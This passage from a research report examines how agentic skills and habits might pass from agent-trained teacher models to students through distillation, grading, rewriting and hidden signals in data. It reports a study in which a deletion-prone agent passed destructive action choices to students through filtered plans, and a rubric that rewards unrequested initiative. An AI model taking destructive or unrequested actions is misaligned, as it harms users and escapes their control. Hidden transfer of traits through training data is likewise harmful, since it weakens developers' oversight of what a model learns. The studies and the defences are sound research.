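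Since S(y) multiplies each term, the loss is large when the student often does things that the teacher would hardly ever do. For example, suppose each action is a single token, and the teacher opens a file half the time, runs the tests almost half the time, and deletes the file 0.1% of the time. A student that always opens the file has a divergence of 0.69. A student that opens it half the time and deletes it half the time has a divergence of 3.1. Dropping one of the teacher's good options therefore raises the loss much less than often choosing a bad one.

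In a version that needs less compute, the developer scores only the token the student wrote, using log( T / S ) as the reward. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3, and training makes the token less probable. This method works even in situations the teacher would never have entered, because the teacher can score any text it is given. Each token gets its own score, whereas a test at the end of the run gives one score for the whole run.

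Tools complicate on-policy distillation because, as Park and colleagues note, a bad tool call has already run by the time the teacher scores it, and its result affects everything the student does next. In their version, the teacher checks the student's text in short pieces before the harness can execute a call. If a token is not among the teacher's most likely choices, the teacher replaces it with its own top choice. After the same amount of later reinforcement learning, students trained this way scored 2.5 points higher on search tasks and 2.8 points higher on image tasks than students trained with ordinary on-policy distillation.

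On-policy distillation doesn't need an environment. A student could write solutions to maths problems while an agent-trained teacher scored every token. This would involve no agent runs, and none of Developer A's three bans would forbid it.

### One model from more than ten specialists

The leading open-weight models are now trained this way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a two-stage procedure. After pretraining, the company made separate specialists for fields such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. For each specialist, it fine-tuned a copy of the same base model on examples from one field, then improved it with reinforcement learning on that field's tasks. To run agents during training and evaluation, the company built a platform that manages hundreds of thousands of isolated environments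 at once.

DeepSeek then used on-policy distillation to merge more than ten teachers into one student, with the loss

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ × D(S ‖ Tᵢ),

where Tᵢ is the i-th specialist and wᵢ is the weight that DeepSeek gives it. On a maths problem the student learns mainly from the maths specialist, and on a programming task from the coding specialist. DeepSeek compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, because the cheaper estimate from a single token is noisy and often makes training unstable. In the company's previous model, a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks had done the job that merging does now.

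Agent training can affect such a model's mathematics even though the maths came from a maths specialist, and even when nobody gives the model tools. The merged student has one set of weights, and training it to match the agent specialist changes weights that it also uses for maths. The maths specialist probably had some agent training too. DeepSeek had already added agentic data in mid-training, a late phase of pretraining, to make the base model better at coding. If that data included recorded runs, as its name suggests, then every specialist descended from a model with agent training in the sense used here.

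A released model may therefore have had agent training even if a developer uses it only for mathematics. Researchers already use such models to produce reasoning data. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), an October paper on distilling reasoning from models that hide their working, uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 as teachers. It describes GLM-5.2 as designed for long-horizon tasks, meaning tasks that take many steps. The choice makes sense for anyone who wants good solutions, since released models that reason well now tend to have had agent training too. A cautious developer would assume that a general-purpose model released in 2026 has had agent training unless its maker documents otherwise. The developer would still need to measure whether the model's maths solutions pass on any agentic skill.

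### Data that a ban on recorded runs might miss

Developer A's third ban mentions recorded agent runs, so A has to decide which datasets that term covers. A record of one function call contains a request, a description of the available tools and the correct call. It isn't a run, because it doesn't include a result or a further choice based on that result. A developer could easily acquire many such records, because ToolACE, a method Park and colleagues cite, generates and checks them automatically.

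Examples of single tool calls teach the format and some judgement about which tool fits a request. The format alone may matter a lot for a small model, since Kang and colleagues' untrained students often wrote code that the harness couldn't use. Park and colleagues found that their method lost its advantage when they suppressed the teacher's corrections inside tool calls. This suggests that much of the useful signal is in the calls, at least for students that already act in an environment. But a single call can't show what to do when the result is unexpected. A ban aimed at agentic skill could reasonably permit a few single-call examples to teach format, but on present evidence it would be hard to argue that millions of them are harmless.

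Code-execution transcripts are easier to overlook because they look like mathematics. A typical one contains a problem, some reasoning, a short Python program, its output, and more reasoning that leads to the answer. Kang and colleagues' maths runs have this form, and they are agent runs because the teacher could read an error message and rewrite its program. If someone published those runs as a dataset of maths solutions with code, A's staff might accept it without question. They should look for choices that follow an observation, such as a change of approach after the teacher reads a program's output. A solution with one program and its output at the end contains no such choice.

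A summary of a finished run can contain no trace of the run it came from. Luo and colleagues give an invented example in which a coding agent must update a project for a new version of a library. The agent replaces an outdated function everywhere, and the one test for the problem passes, but the full test suite shows that something else has broken. The agent undoes the change, writes a small wrapper that supports the new version while preserving the old behaviour, and runs all the tests again. A person or a model can then remove the project's details and keep the strategy, which might read, "Prefer a local fix, and run every test before you keep it."

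That sentence contains no actions or observations, and an experienced programmer could have written it. Luo and colleagues still count passing on such strategies as agent distillation, whether the student stores them as notes or is trained on them. Their example is only an illustration, so it does not show how much skill a student would gain from training on thousands of such summaries. The gain could be small, since human programmers have published the same kind of advice for decades. A ban on anything derived from an agent run would cover these summaries, but A could enforce it only if whoever wrote them had recorded their source.

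## Learning from an agent-trained model's reasoning, grades and rewritten text

Developer A's three bans still allow it to take solutions and grades from other models, and would also allow it to use a model to write practice problems or clean up its web text. How much of a teacher's experience as an agent could reach the student depends on what the teacher supplies. Pages of working give the student much more to copy than a score of 4 out of 5.

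### What a maths solution can show

Suppose A asks its teacher how many ways there are to cover a 2-by-10 strip with dominoes. The teacher starts with shorter strips and finds one way for length 1, two for length 2 and three for length 3. It guesses that the number of ways always equals the length, then checks length 4, finds five ways and drops the guess. An agent fixing a bug does much the same when it breaks the task into parts, tries something, sees it fail and goes back.

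A teacher with no agent training would probably write a similar solution, because reasoning training also rewards checking one's work. OpenAI's 2024 *o1 system card*, the safety document for its first reasoning model, reports that the model learned through training to try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. The card describes only one model and doesn't compare teachers with and without agent training, so agent training might still strengthen these habits.

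Agent training adds practice with results that come from outside the model. An agent discovers that a file isn't where it expected and changes its plan. It also has to decide when to look something up instead of thinking longer, and which actions are too risky because it can't undo them. A teacher writing a maths solution without tools has few chances to show these skills, because it works out every result itself. Kimi-Dev offers similar evidence, since its training improved the model's first fix much more than its use of feedback. Leakage through maths solutions may therefore be small, although its size can't be inferred from that experiment.

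Science problems leave more room for agentic skill to matter. If A asks which experiment would separate two explanations of a chemical reaction, a good answer plans some actions and explains what to do after each possible result. A teacher with long practice in real environments might write better contingency plans than one without it. A's student would then learn from text that resembles an agent's planning, even though nobody carried out the plans.

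### Tools that are not there

According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, both models use tools inside their chains of thought, for example to crop an image, search the web or analyse data in Python. If a developer collects chains of thought like these from a teacher and deletes the tool calls and their results to get plain text, some sentences that depended on them may remain, such as "The script gives 4.37, so the second root is the right one." A student fine-tuned on enough of these sentences would learn to report the output of scripts it never ran.

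Invented tool use can also arise without such a teacher. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), Yin and colleagues measured how often models make up tools or misuse them. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), their benchmark covers two situations in which the model should decline, one where it has no tool and one where it has only an irrelevant tool. Reinforcement learning on tasks with tools increased invented tool use. It also rose when Yin and colleagues trained a model on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems that involve no tools, and when they changed only the prompt so that the same model reasoned before answering.

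Yin and colleagues suggest that training which rewards confident step-by-step reasoning teaches a model to fill gaps with plausible content. That may explain why a model makes things up, but not how it learned what a tool call looks like. GSM8K can't have taught it that, so the model must have learned it earlier, perhaps from documentation or agent runs. An agent-trained teacher could increase both the student's familiarity with tools and its tendency to make things up.

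Invented tool use is therefore weak evidence that a model's teacher had agent training. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 30% of students of agent-trained teachers invented tool use, compared with 20% of students of teachers without agent training. If the two kinds of teacher were equally likely beforehand, seeing a model invent tool use would raise the probability that its teacher was agent-trained from 50% to only 60%.

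The habit is also hard to remove. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* reports that telling the model in its prompt not to invent tools helped only marginally, and that training it on preferred and rejected answers reduced the habit only by making the model less useful. A developer would do better to look for leftover references to tools in a teacher's solutions before training on them.

### A grader that never writes a word

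A's model never reads anything that its grader wrote, but the grades still change how it answers. In reinforcement learning, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With that penalty, the ideal outcome of training is

new probability of answer y = old probability of y × exp( score(y) / β ) / Z.

The constant β sets how strong the penalty is, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this formula, in which grades multiply the probabilities the student already gives to its answers. Grades can therefore turn a rare habit into a common one, but on their own they are a poor way to teach an entirely new skill, because the grader will hardly ever get to score an answer that the student almost never gives.

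Suppose a student asks why a titration (a measurement of concentration in chemistry) came out 4% too high. A's model usually explains the likely causes. In 5% of its answers it also drafts a new procedure, schedules three follow-up tests and offers to take over the analysis. An invented rubric, the list of criteria for the grader, scores the two kinds of answer like this:

| Criterion | Maximum | Explains the causes | Also plans and starts further work |
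|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shows its reasoning | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Goes as far as it can without being asked | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 10 |

When β is 1, the 3-point advantage multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 20, and its share rises from 5% to 51%. This increase comes from the rubric A wrote, which rewards initiative.

The inherited version is harder to notice. A's rubric might reward only "helpful" answers, and an agent-trained grader might give one extra point for unrequested work because its training rewarded finishing whole tasks. That point would raise the share from 5% to about 13%. After three rounds of training with the same penalty, each starting from the previous result, the share would again be 51%.

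This example assumes that agent training makes a grader give higher scores to answers that show initiative, which is plausible but needs measuring. A tester could check this easily, without a student model, by writing pairs of answers that differ only in whether they include unrequested next steps and having an agent-trained and an agent-free grader score both answers in each pair.

A reasoning model can avoid picking up an agent-trained grader's preferences wherever a program can check the answers instead. It is most exposed to those preferences on open-ended scientific questions. A teacher that scores every token, as in on-policy distillation, passes on far more than one that gives a single grade per answer.

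### A model from 1930 that wrote listicles

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a similar case in which the transfer is visible. The team trained a language model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 because they wanted a conversation partner with no modern knowledge or manners. Like Developer A, they tried to leave something out of a model and then relied on other models that had it.

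The talkie team fine-tuned the model on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works, because ready-made chat data would have brought in modern ideas of how an assistant should behave. But they still needed a judge to improve its ability to follow instructions, and they chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained talkie with direct preference optimization, a method that makes the better of two answers more probable. Claude's average rating of talkie's answers to test questions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. In a final stage, the team fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

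Levine and colleagues conclude that AI feedback inevitably made talkie's behaviour less true to its period. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters came out of reinforcement learning "speaking in listicles", the list-format articles common on the web. It picked up this style without reading any listicles written by the AI judge.

The evidence is only a remark, though. Levine and colleagues give no count of lists before and after training, don't name the smaller model's judge, and didn't train a copy with a different judge. Cookbooks and encyclopedias contain many list-like entries, so the judge may have strengthened a habit that fine-tuning had started. That would fit the formula, in which grades multiply what is already there. The result makes it plausible that a grader can pass on habits its users are trying to keep out, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is or that it extends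 to agency. A slightly greater readiness to act could also go unnoticed in A's model for a long time, because it is harder to recognise than a listicle from 1930.

### Who writes the questions?

A model can influence a student through the questions alone. Levine and colleagues trained talkie on synthetic prompts that asked it to summarise documents, supply information and hold a conversation over several turns. Talkie wrote its own answers, but the prompts set the tasks that people give a modern chatbot.

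If A asks an agent-trained model for "challenging science problems", some may read like project briefs. One might describe a laboratory with a broken freezer, 200 unlabelled samples and two days to save them. A student trained on thousands of these will practise setting priorities and planning ahead, whoever writes the answers. A can at least notice this, because the problems are short enough to read and sort by type.

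When the model filters a web crawl, it adds even less of its own, since it only decides whether to keep each document. Its decisions can still change the mix of documents the student trains on. Suppose 1% of the documents are accounts of someone working through a technical problem, and the filter is five times as likely to keep these as anything else. They would then make up almost 5% of the filtered text, so the student would see about five times as many of these human-written accounts for the same amount of training.

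Rephrasing gives the teacher much more influence because it writes every word. The source text is supposed to fix the content, but the talkie project shows how that can fail. Its sources were all on paper, so the team needed software to transcribe page images. Systems built on modern vision-language models (which take both images and text) made fewer errors overall, but they sometimes inserted modern facts into the old documents, even though transcription should leave a model almost no room to add its own knowledge.

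The older software had a different drawback. For the same amount of computing, a model trained on its transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning rules raised this to about 70%. Levine and colleagues are now building their own transcription system for old documents. A developer that wants a rewriting model without agent training faces much the same choice, since the best model available may be agent-trained.

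### Rewriting the web for Scientist AI

The choice of rewriting tool matters a great deal for Scientist AI, which depends on rewritten text. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said the plan was to transform all the data used to train current frontier models, not just the scientific part. People can't do this by hand, and Bengio and colleagues describe the process as automated, but there is no finished algorithm, so the choice of tool is still open.

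The tool would have to judge which scientific findings are secure enough to include as facts. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, but in his talk Bengio classed even claims in scientific papers as communication acts, which are records of what somebody said. If a language model is used to make this judgement, what it treats as established becomes part of the training data.

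Agent runs would be particularly awkward to rewrite. Suppose a posted run ends with the agent writing "The fix works and all tests pass." A rewriting model might mistakenly record this as the output of an executed program instead of the agent's claim, and the Predictor would then learn to treat agents' reports as fact. An agent-trained rewriting model might make this mistake more often if it tends to accept text that resembles its own.

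The safety theorem would not detect such a mistake, because it measures danger relative to the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign after seeing the dataset. If the rewriting model has distorted the dataset, the posterior is distorted too, and training pushes the Predictor towards the wrong target. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate manipulation of the data from their analysis and think that harmful selection is very unlikely to happen by accident. A rewriting model with a consistent bias falls between these two cases, because nobody intends the harm but the errors all point in the same direction.

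The format offers some protection, because a statement with a source and a date leaves little room for a teacher's style, unlike a freely rephrased paragraph. The process also errs on the safe side by default, since recording a fact as a claim makes it less useful as evidence but doesn't mislead the Predictor. Bengio expects rather little of the data to qualify as factual, so LawZero could have people check a random sample of the factual records, where an error would do the most damage.

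A generator in the design proposes explanations for the Predictor to assess. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the generator doesn't need to meet the same safety standard, because the neutral Predictor judges whatever it proposes. That argument may not be enough to justify building the generator from an ordinary agent-trained model, because in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues the generator's statements also contribute to the Predictor's training. The generator would then indirectly influence what the Predictor learns, as a model that writes practice questions influences its student. The Predictor would still have to fit its answers to the data, which limits that influence but doesn't remove it.

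Bengio also suggested testing whether statements keep their ordinary meaning by comparing the system's understanding with that of "a normal LLM" (a large language model). This comparison would pass nothing to the Predictor if developers used it only as a test, but it would start to pass something on if they repeatedly used it to choose the versions of the system that agreed better with the LLM.

### How much gets through

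One way to compare these routes is to count bits, where one bit is enough to record a yes-or-no answer. A grade on a five-point scale carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. 500,000 grades therefore give A at most about 1.2 million bits from the grader, roughly the size of a short novel when compressed.

How much a student can learn from a reasoning trace depends on how much worse it predicts the text than the teacher does. Suppose this gap starts at 0.1 bits per token and a trace has 5,000 tokens (both figures are invented). The student could then learn up to 500 bits from each trace and up to 250 million bits from A's 500,000 traces, about 200 times as much as from the grades. It would actually learn less, because the gap shrinks as it learns, and most of what it learned would concern mathematics rather than the teacher's training as an agent.

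By this measure, reasoning traces rank first. Rewritten text ranks second because the teacher chooses the wording but the source limits the content, and a strict format like Scientist AI's limits it much further. Grades rank third, and choosing documents ranks close to them, as does writing problems when the student trains only on the answers.

The order could be different for effects on behaviour. A tendency to do more than the user asked takes very few bits to convey, and a biased grader would convey it again with every batch of answers. Grades also act on the student's own tendencies, whereas most of a maths trace has nothing to do with taking initiative. A developer worried mainly about propensity should therefore examine its grader at least as carefully as its traces.

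### The missing experiment

None of the studies described so far varies only the teacher's agent training. To test reasoning traces directly, experimenters could turn the earlier idea of two teacher copies into a full procedure:

1. Pretrain a base model on text from before 2021, when almost nobody had published runs by language-model agents.
2. Train it to reason on maths and science problems with checkable answers, using no other model's output.
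3. Make two copies. Give one agent training, and give the other the same amount of extra training on maths and science.
4. Have both copies solve the same 50,000 problems without tools. Keep the problems that both solve, and match the solutions for length.
5. Fine-tune identical students on each set of solutions, in the same order, and repeat this several times with different random seeds.

Without the extra maths in step 3, the agent-trained copy might be a better teacher simply because it had trained for longer. Step 1 is difficult because filtering by date can miss later text. Talkie's filter was supposed to remove everything after 1930, but the model still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. The experimenters would have to search the old text for stray agent runs as well as relying on dates.

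The experimenters could then use the same two teachers to test the other routes. To test grades, they would have each teacher score the students' own answers under an identical rubric. To test rewriting, they would have each teacher rephrase the same documents, then train new students on the results. In every case they would test the students for skill, propensity and latent ability, and add a maths test to show whether one teacher was simply better at teaching.

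The experiment would need a fair number of training runs. Suppose the scores of identical students vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With five students per teacher, a difference of less than about 3 points could easily be chance. With ten per teacher, that threshold falls to about 2 points, and the effect of leakage from maths solutions could well be smaller than 2 points.

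A cheaper version would start from an existing open-weight base model and accept that its pretraining may have included some agent runs. Both teachers would have the same pretraining, so the comparison would still isolate the effect of the agent training added in step 3. However, it might underestimate the total leakage, because both teachers could already pass on whatever they had learned from those runs. A small teacher that is a poor agent also has little agentic skill to leak, so finding no leakage from it would be weak evidence about whether the much stronger agents that a developer might use in 2026 leak skill.

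In the talkie project, Levine and colleagues hope to replace Claude as the judge with their own models trained on old text. If they trained two copies of the same model, one with each kind of judge, they could get an early measure of how many modern habits come from the grades alone.

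## Traits that pass through data which does not show them

In subliminal transfer, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data that shows no sign of the trait. A careful reader therefore cannot find and remove what carries the trait, as they could with a plan or a leftover reference to a tool in the teacher's solution. If agentic skill could spread this way, Developer A could strip every plan and every mention of a tool from its 500,000 reasoning traces, and its model might still become a better agent.

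### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) tells the teacher that it loves owls, for example, and thinks about them all the time. The researchers ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers and discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student is a copy of the same model without the prompt. After fine-tuning on the remaining lists, it names the owl as its favourite animal more often than before.

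As a control, Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned another copy on data that the model had written without such a prompt. Comparing the two copies separates the teacher's influence from the effect of training on numbers in general. Cloud and colleagues also found that traits passed through code and reasoning traces, and from teachers with harmful tendencies. But Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the owl preference did not pass between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

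*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, September 2026) shows that the effect can be large. The researchers fine-tuned each student on 10,000 lists. One Qwen student, whose teacher had a prompt favouring Donald Trump, named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier trained to tell a biased teacher's lists from control lists did little better than chance, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

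### Why the student moves towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved that a single, small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher, whatever the data is about (as restated in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026).

The core of the argument is short. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights, where Δ is small. For some input, such as a list of numbers, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes (the Jacobian). The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

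step = η Jᵀ J Δ,

where η is the learning rate. Multiplying this by Δ shows whether the step goes in the teacher's direction:

Δ · step = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The right-hand side is a square, so it can't be negative. The student moves towards the teacher unless the teacher's training left its outputs on this data unchanged.

For example, a model might have only two weights, with J = (1, 0.5) on lists of numbers. The teacher's training raised the first weight by 0.2 and the second by 0.4, so its output on these lists rose by 0.4. With η at 0.1, the student's first weight rises by 0.04 and its second by 0.02. If raising the second weight also makes the model name owls more often, the student will now name them slightly more often, although it was trained only to match the teacher's output on lists of numbers.

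The square appears because teacher and student share the Jacobian J. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives the same result for a single step and also relies on two models with identical weights having identical Jacobians. If the student started from different weights, its Jacobian would differ from the teacher's, and the product could have either sign.

The theorem also covers only one small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that nothing guarantees the same alignment at later steps, after the student has left the starting point. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that has moved further from the start gives a clearer signal at first, but the student may then recover a smaller fraction of the change. Agent training at a large laboratory probably moves a model much further than the theorem assumes.

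The theorem also covers only the teacher's whole change Δ, and a real teacher has learned many things at once. Suppose Δ is the sum of a change from maths training and a change from agent training. The student's step must point towards the sum, but it can point slightly away from the agent part if the two parts push the outputs in opposite directions. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a student of an agent-trained maths teacher gains any agentic skill, even when student and teacher share a base model.

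### An agent with a habit of deleting

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether an agent's habits can pass to another model through training data filtered to remove signs of them. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks for which deleting something was the right answer, until it chose deletion on more than 80% of such tasks. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless jobs, such as reading files and producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that matched any of 25 deletion-related patterns or named a destructive tool, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

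The student was tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that had unusual login activity. The student could delete the account, but it could also suspend it or flag it for review. In the single-turn test, the student only wrote a plan. In the multi-turn test, the harness carried out the student's tool calls for up to eight turns, and the student could look things up without penalty.

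Two controls used teachers without the deletion habit. One teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other, in the format-matched control, trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with a reversible action in place of each destructive one.

| Model | Destructive first choice, single-turn | Destructive first choice, multi-turn | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
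| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of format-matched teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls show that comparing the student only with the original model overstates the effect. The deleting teacher's plans averaged about 9 to 14 words and went straight to one action, while the original model's averaged about 65 words. The control teachers wrote in the same abrupt style, and their students learned to commit at once to an action, which was sometimes destructive. When students could investigate first, both controls' students came within 2 points of the original model's rate of destructive first choices, while the deleting teacher's student stayed 20 points above the format-matched control. Measuring leakage requires a comparison like the one with the format-matched control, where the two teachers differ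 in little except the trait.

The results vary a lot between training runs. The 35.5% is the average of three runs that scored 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, so its standard error is about 15 points. All three runs scored above the original model's 1.2%, which makes some effect likely, but its size is very uncertain. Larger Qwen models also showed the effect, with gains of 29 points at 14 billion parameters and 16 points at 32 billion.

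Evidence for transfer between model families is weaker. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher chose destruction first in 25.5% of trials, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen model, and one of its three runs scored only 3.6%. Dang and colleagues ran their controls only with Llama students, where the random-task teacher alone added 15 points in the single-turn test. The Qwen student's 9-point increase may therefore be unrelated to the deletion habit.

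Dang and colleagues also tried TerminalBench, a benchmark of real shell tasks, with a teacher that tended to give every user full permissions on a file. The student did this first on 2 of the 26 tasks where it changed permissions, and the original model never did. They say this could be noise and do not base their claim on it. In a separate shell-command test, rates were higher in four of five set-ups, but the test ran only once on 20 tasks. They had also first tested the deletion habit on 20 tasks, and the effects shrank when they used 100.

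The student kept its general abilities and almost never took destructive actions on tasks that explicitly forbade them, but its default changed on tasks where the instructions left the choice open. This report classes that as a change in propensity, since the original Llama could already call a deletion tool.

### The filter as a possible carrier

Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted the habit. Writing style can't explain it, since the control teachers wrote in the same style. Copying the visible actions can't explain it either. The plans left after filtering contained less consequential actions than the format-matched teacher's plans, so a student that imitated them closely should have become more cautious.

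The filter itself may partly explain the transfer. It removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the deleting teacher's plans in the three runs, and almost none of the control teachers' plans. The run that lost the most plans produced the most destructive student, and the run that lost the fewest produced the least destructive. The filter mostly removes tasks on which the teacher wanted to delete something, so the pattern of missing tasks reflects the teacher's habit even though no remaining plan does. An auditor who reads the plans one at a time would not notice this pattern. Dang and colleagues had a language model check all 1,200 filtered plans. It flagged one, and removing that plan did not reduce the average transfer.

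A simpler explanation for the pattern is that a teacher with a stronger habit loses more plans to the filter and would probably also pass on more of the habit by any other route. In the larger models, the filter removed little and the habit still passed, so heavy filtering isn't necessary for transfer. But Developer A could face the same issue if it deleted every trace that contained planning, because the remaining problems would depend on when its teacher tends to plan.

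### Is it an artifact of cheap fine-tuning?

Dang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), as most experiments on subliminal transfer do. This method freezes each of the model's weight matrices W₀ and trains only a small correction,

W = W₀ + (α / r) B A,

where B and A are thin matrices, r is the rank and α sets the size of the correction. Full fine-tuning of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536.

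Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal transfer is an artifact of low-rank fine-tuning. In their experiments, a preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Transfer weakened at higher ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. They argue that at some ranks the student can match the teacher's numbers only through a correction that also contains the preference.

They also found the effect fragile. One student, fine-tuned with Qwen's default system prompt, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same prompt and 12.9% when the system prompt was empty, compared with 8.9% for the original model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), by Blank and colleagues, supports the low-rank account, since full fine-tuning produced no transfer in any of three models. Plain gradient descent also failed to produce transfer, and only adaptive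 optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight, did so reliably.

Other results contradict the strong form of this claim and show that subliminal transfer does not require LoRA. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (2026), Feng found transfer at every LoRA rank and with full fine-tuning, after tuning the learning rate and the amount of data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo also found it in a small model, Pythia-160M, with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, although this took a much higher learning rate. Transfer depends heavily on how the student is trained, so the earlier failures probably reflect the settings the experimenters chose.

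The reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues can't settle this question because it used LoRA at rank 8 throughout. It does show that the effect depends heavily on the model. The effect was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and close to zero in Ministral, which is similar in size to Qwen. Some Qwen students even became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal.

### How weak signals add up, and how to limit them

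A signal that no reader can find in any one example can still add up over thousands of them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure it with a preference gap. For a list of numbers r written in response to a prompt p, the gap is

G = log P(r | biased system prompt, p) − average of log P(r | neutral system prompt, p).

If the owl prompt makes a list 20% more likely, G is log 1.2, or about 0.18. G is negative for some lists, but its average over everything the biased teacher writes is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which can't be negative. Each fine-tuning step then tends to move the student a little along the direction that separates the biased prompt from the neutral ones. Liu and colleagues call this movement drift.

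In a single training step, the gap barely predicted how the student moved, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. Liu and colleagues then sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. Across the ten students, the correlation between gap and drift was 0.77 to 0.85. The two sets of correlations are not directly comparable, because averaging within groups removes noise and that alone raises a correlation. Still, the second result is what we would expect if the effect accumulated slowly.

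Liu and colleagues used the same account to design a defence, a penalty that applies only when the student drifts too far along the monitored direction. It cut the rate of malicious answers passed on by a misaligned teacher from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of performance on the main task. Developers can use it only if they already know which trait to watch for. For agentic propensity, they could perhaps build the direction from prompts that encourage a model to take the initiative, though this would need testing.

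*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty that doesn't depend on the trait. It discourages the student from departing from its original probabilities, at full strength during the first pass through the data and then gradually less. Some of the experiments are especially relevant to Developer A because they used reasoning traces. A teacher with a favourite animal solved maths word problems, and the researchers removed wrong answers and any mention of the animal.

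Averaged over five models, ordinary fine-tuning on these traces raised the probability of naming the animal by 3.3 percentage points. With the penalty, the rise was 0.9 points, and accuracy on the maths problems improved by 22.2 points instead of 23.0. Most of the average rise without the penalty came from Gemma, where the preference rose by 13.3 points. In the other four models it rose by about 1 point or less. Maths solutions can therefore pass on an unrelated preference, but in these experiments the effect was usually very small. In one model, Llama-3-8B, the penalty reduced the maths improvement by about 7 points.

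For a trait that nobody has named, Egan and colleagues propose comparing several fine-tuning runs. They have one teacher write datasets on different tasks, then fine-tune the same base model separately on each and record how its weights change. They assume that the hidden trait affects every run about equally, while useful skills vary from task to task. For each direction in the space of weights, they compute

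inconsistency = variance across datasets / (mean across datasets)².

If three datasets move the model by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along one direction and by 5, 1 and 9 along another, the inconsistency is about 0.007 for the first direction and 0.43 for the second. The method therefore favours the first, even though its changes are smaller. Strengthening a direction chosen this way revealed the trait by making models mention the hidden animal in unrelated answers. Removing the direction suppressed the trait with almost no loss of task performance.

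This method could help a developer look for inherited propensity, but it would probably miss inherited skill. Egan and colleagues treat skills as what distillation is supposed to pass on, and they design the method to leave them alone. Agentic skill might draw on the same changes as careful reasoning and vary between tasks in the same way, in which case the method would classify it as something to keep.

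### Can a skill pass this way?

A model needs no new ability to acquire a preference. The student in the owl experiment could already write the word "owl". *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that such experiments can't show whether a student has acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept of the animal. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues describe the traits they chose as simplistic.

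Blank and colleagues give a further reason to doubt that skills pass as easily as these traits do. They found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. One fixed vector may be enough to make a model favour owls, but it is harder to see how it could teach a model to repair software.

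Dubiński and colleagues tested skills directly. Three of the four also worked on the original study. The first skill they tested was counting how often a letter occurs in a list of words. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got this right 27.3% of the time. They fine-tuned a teacher on 39,600 labelled examples until it scored 97.6%, then had it answer 11,000 everyday instructions and filtered out anything about letters or spelling. A student fine-tuned on these answers scored 44.1% at counting. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%.

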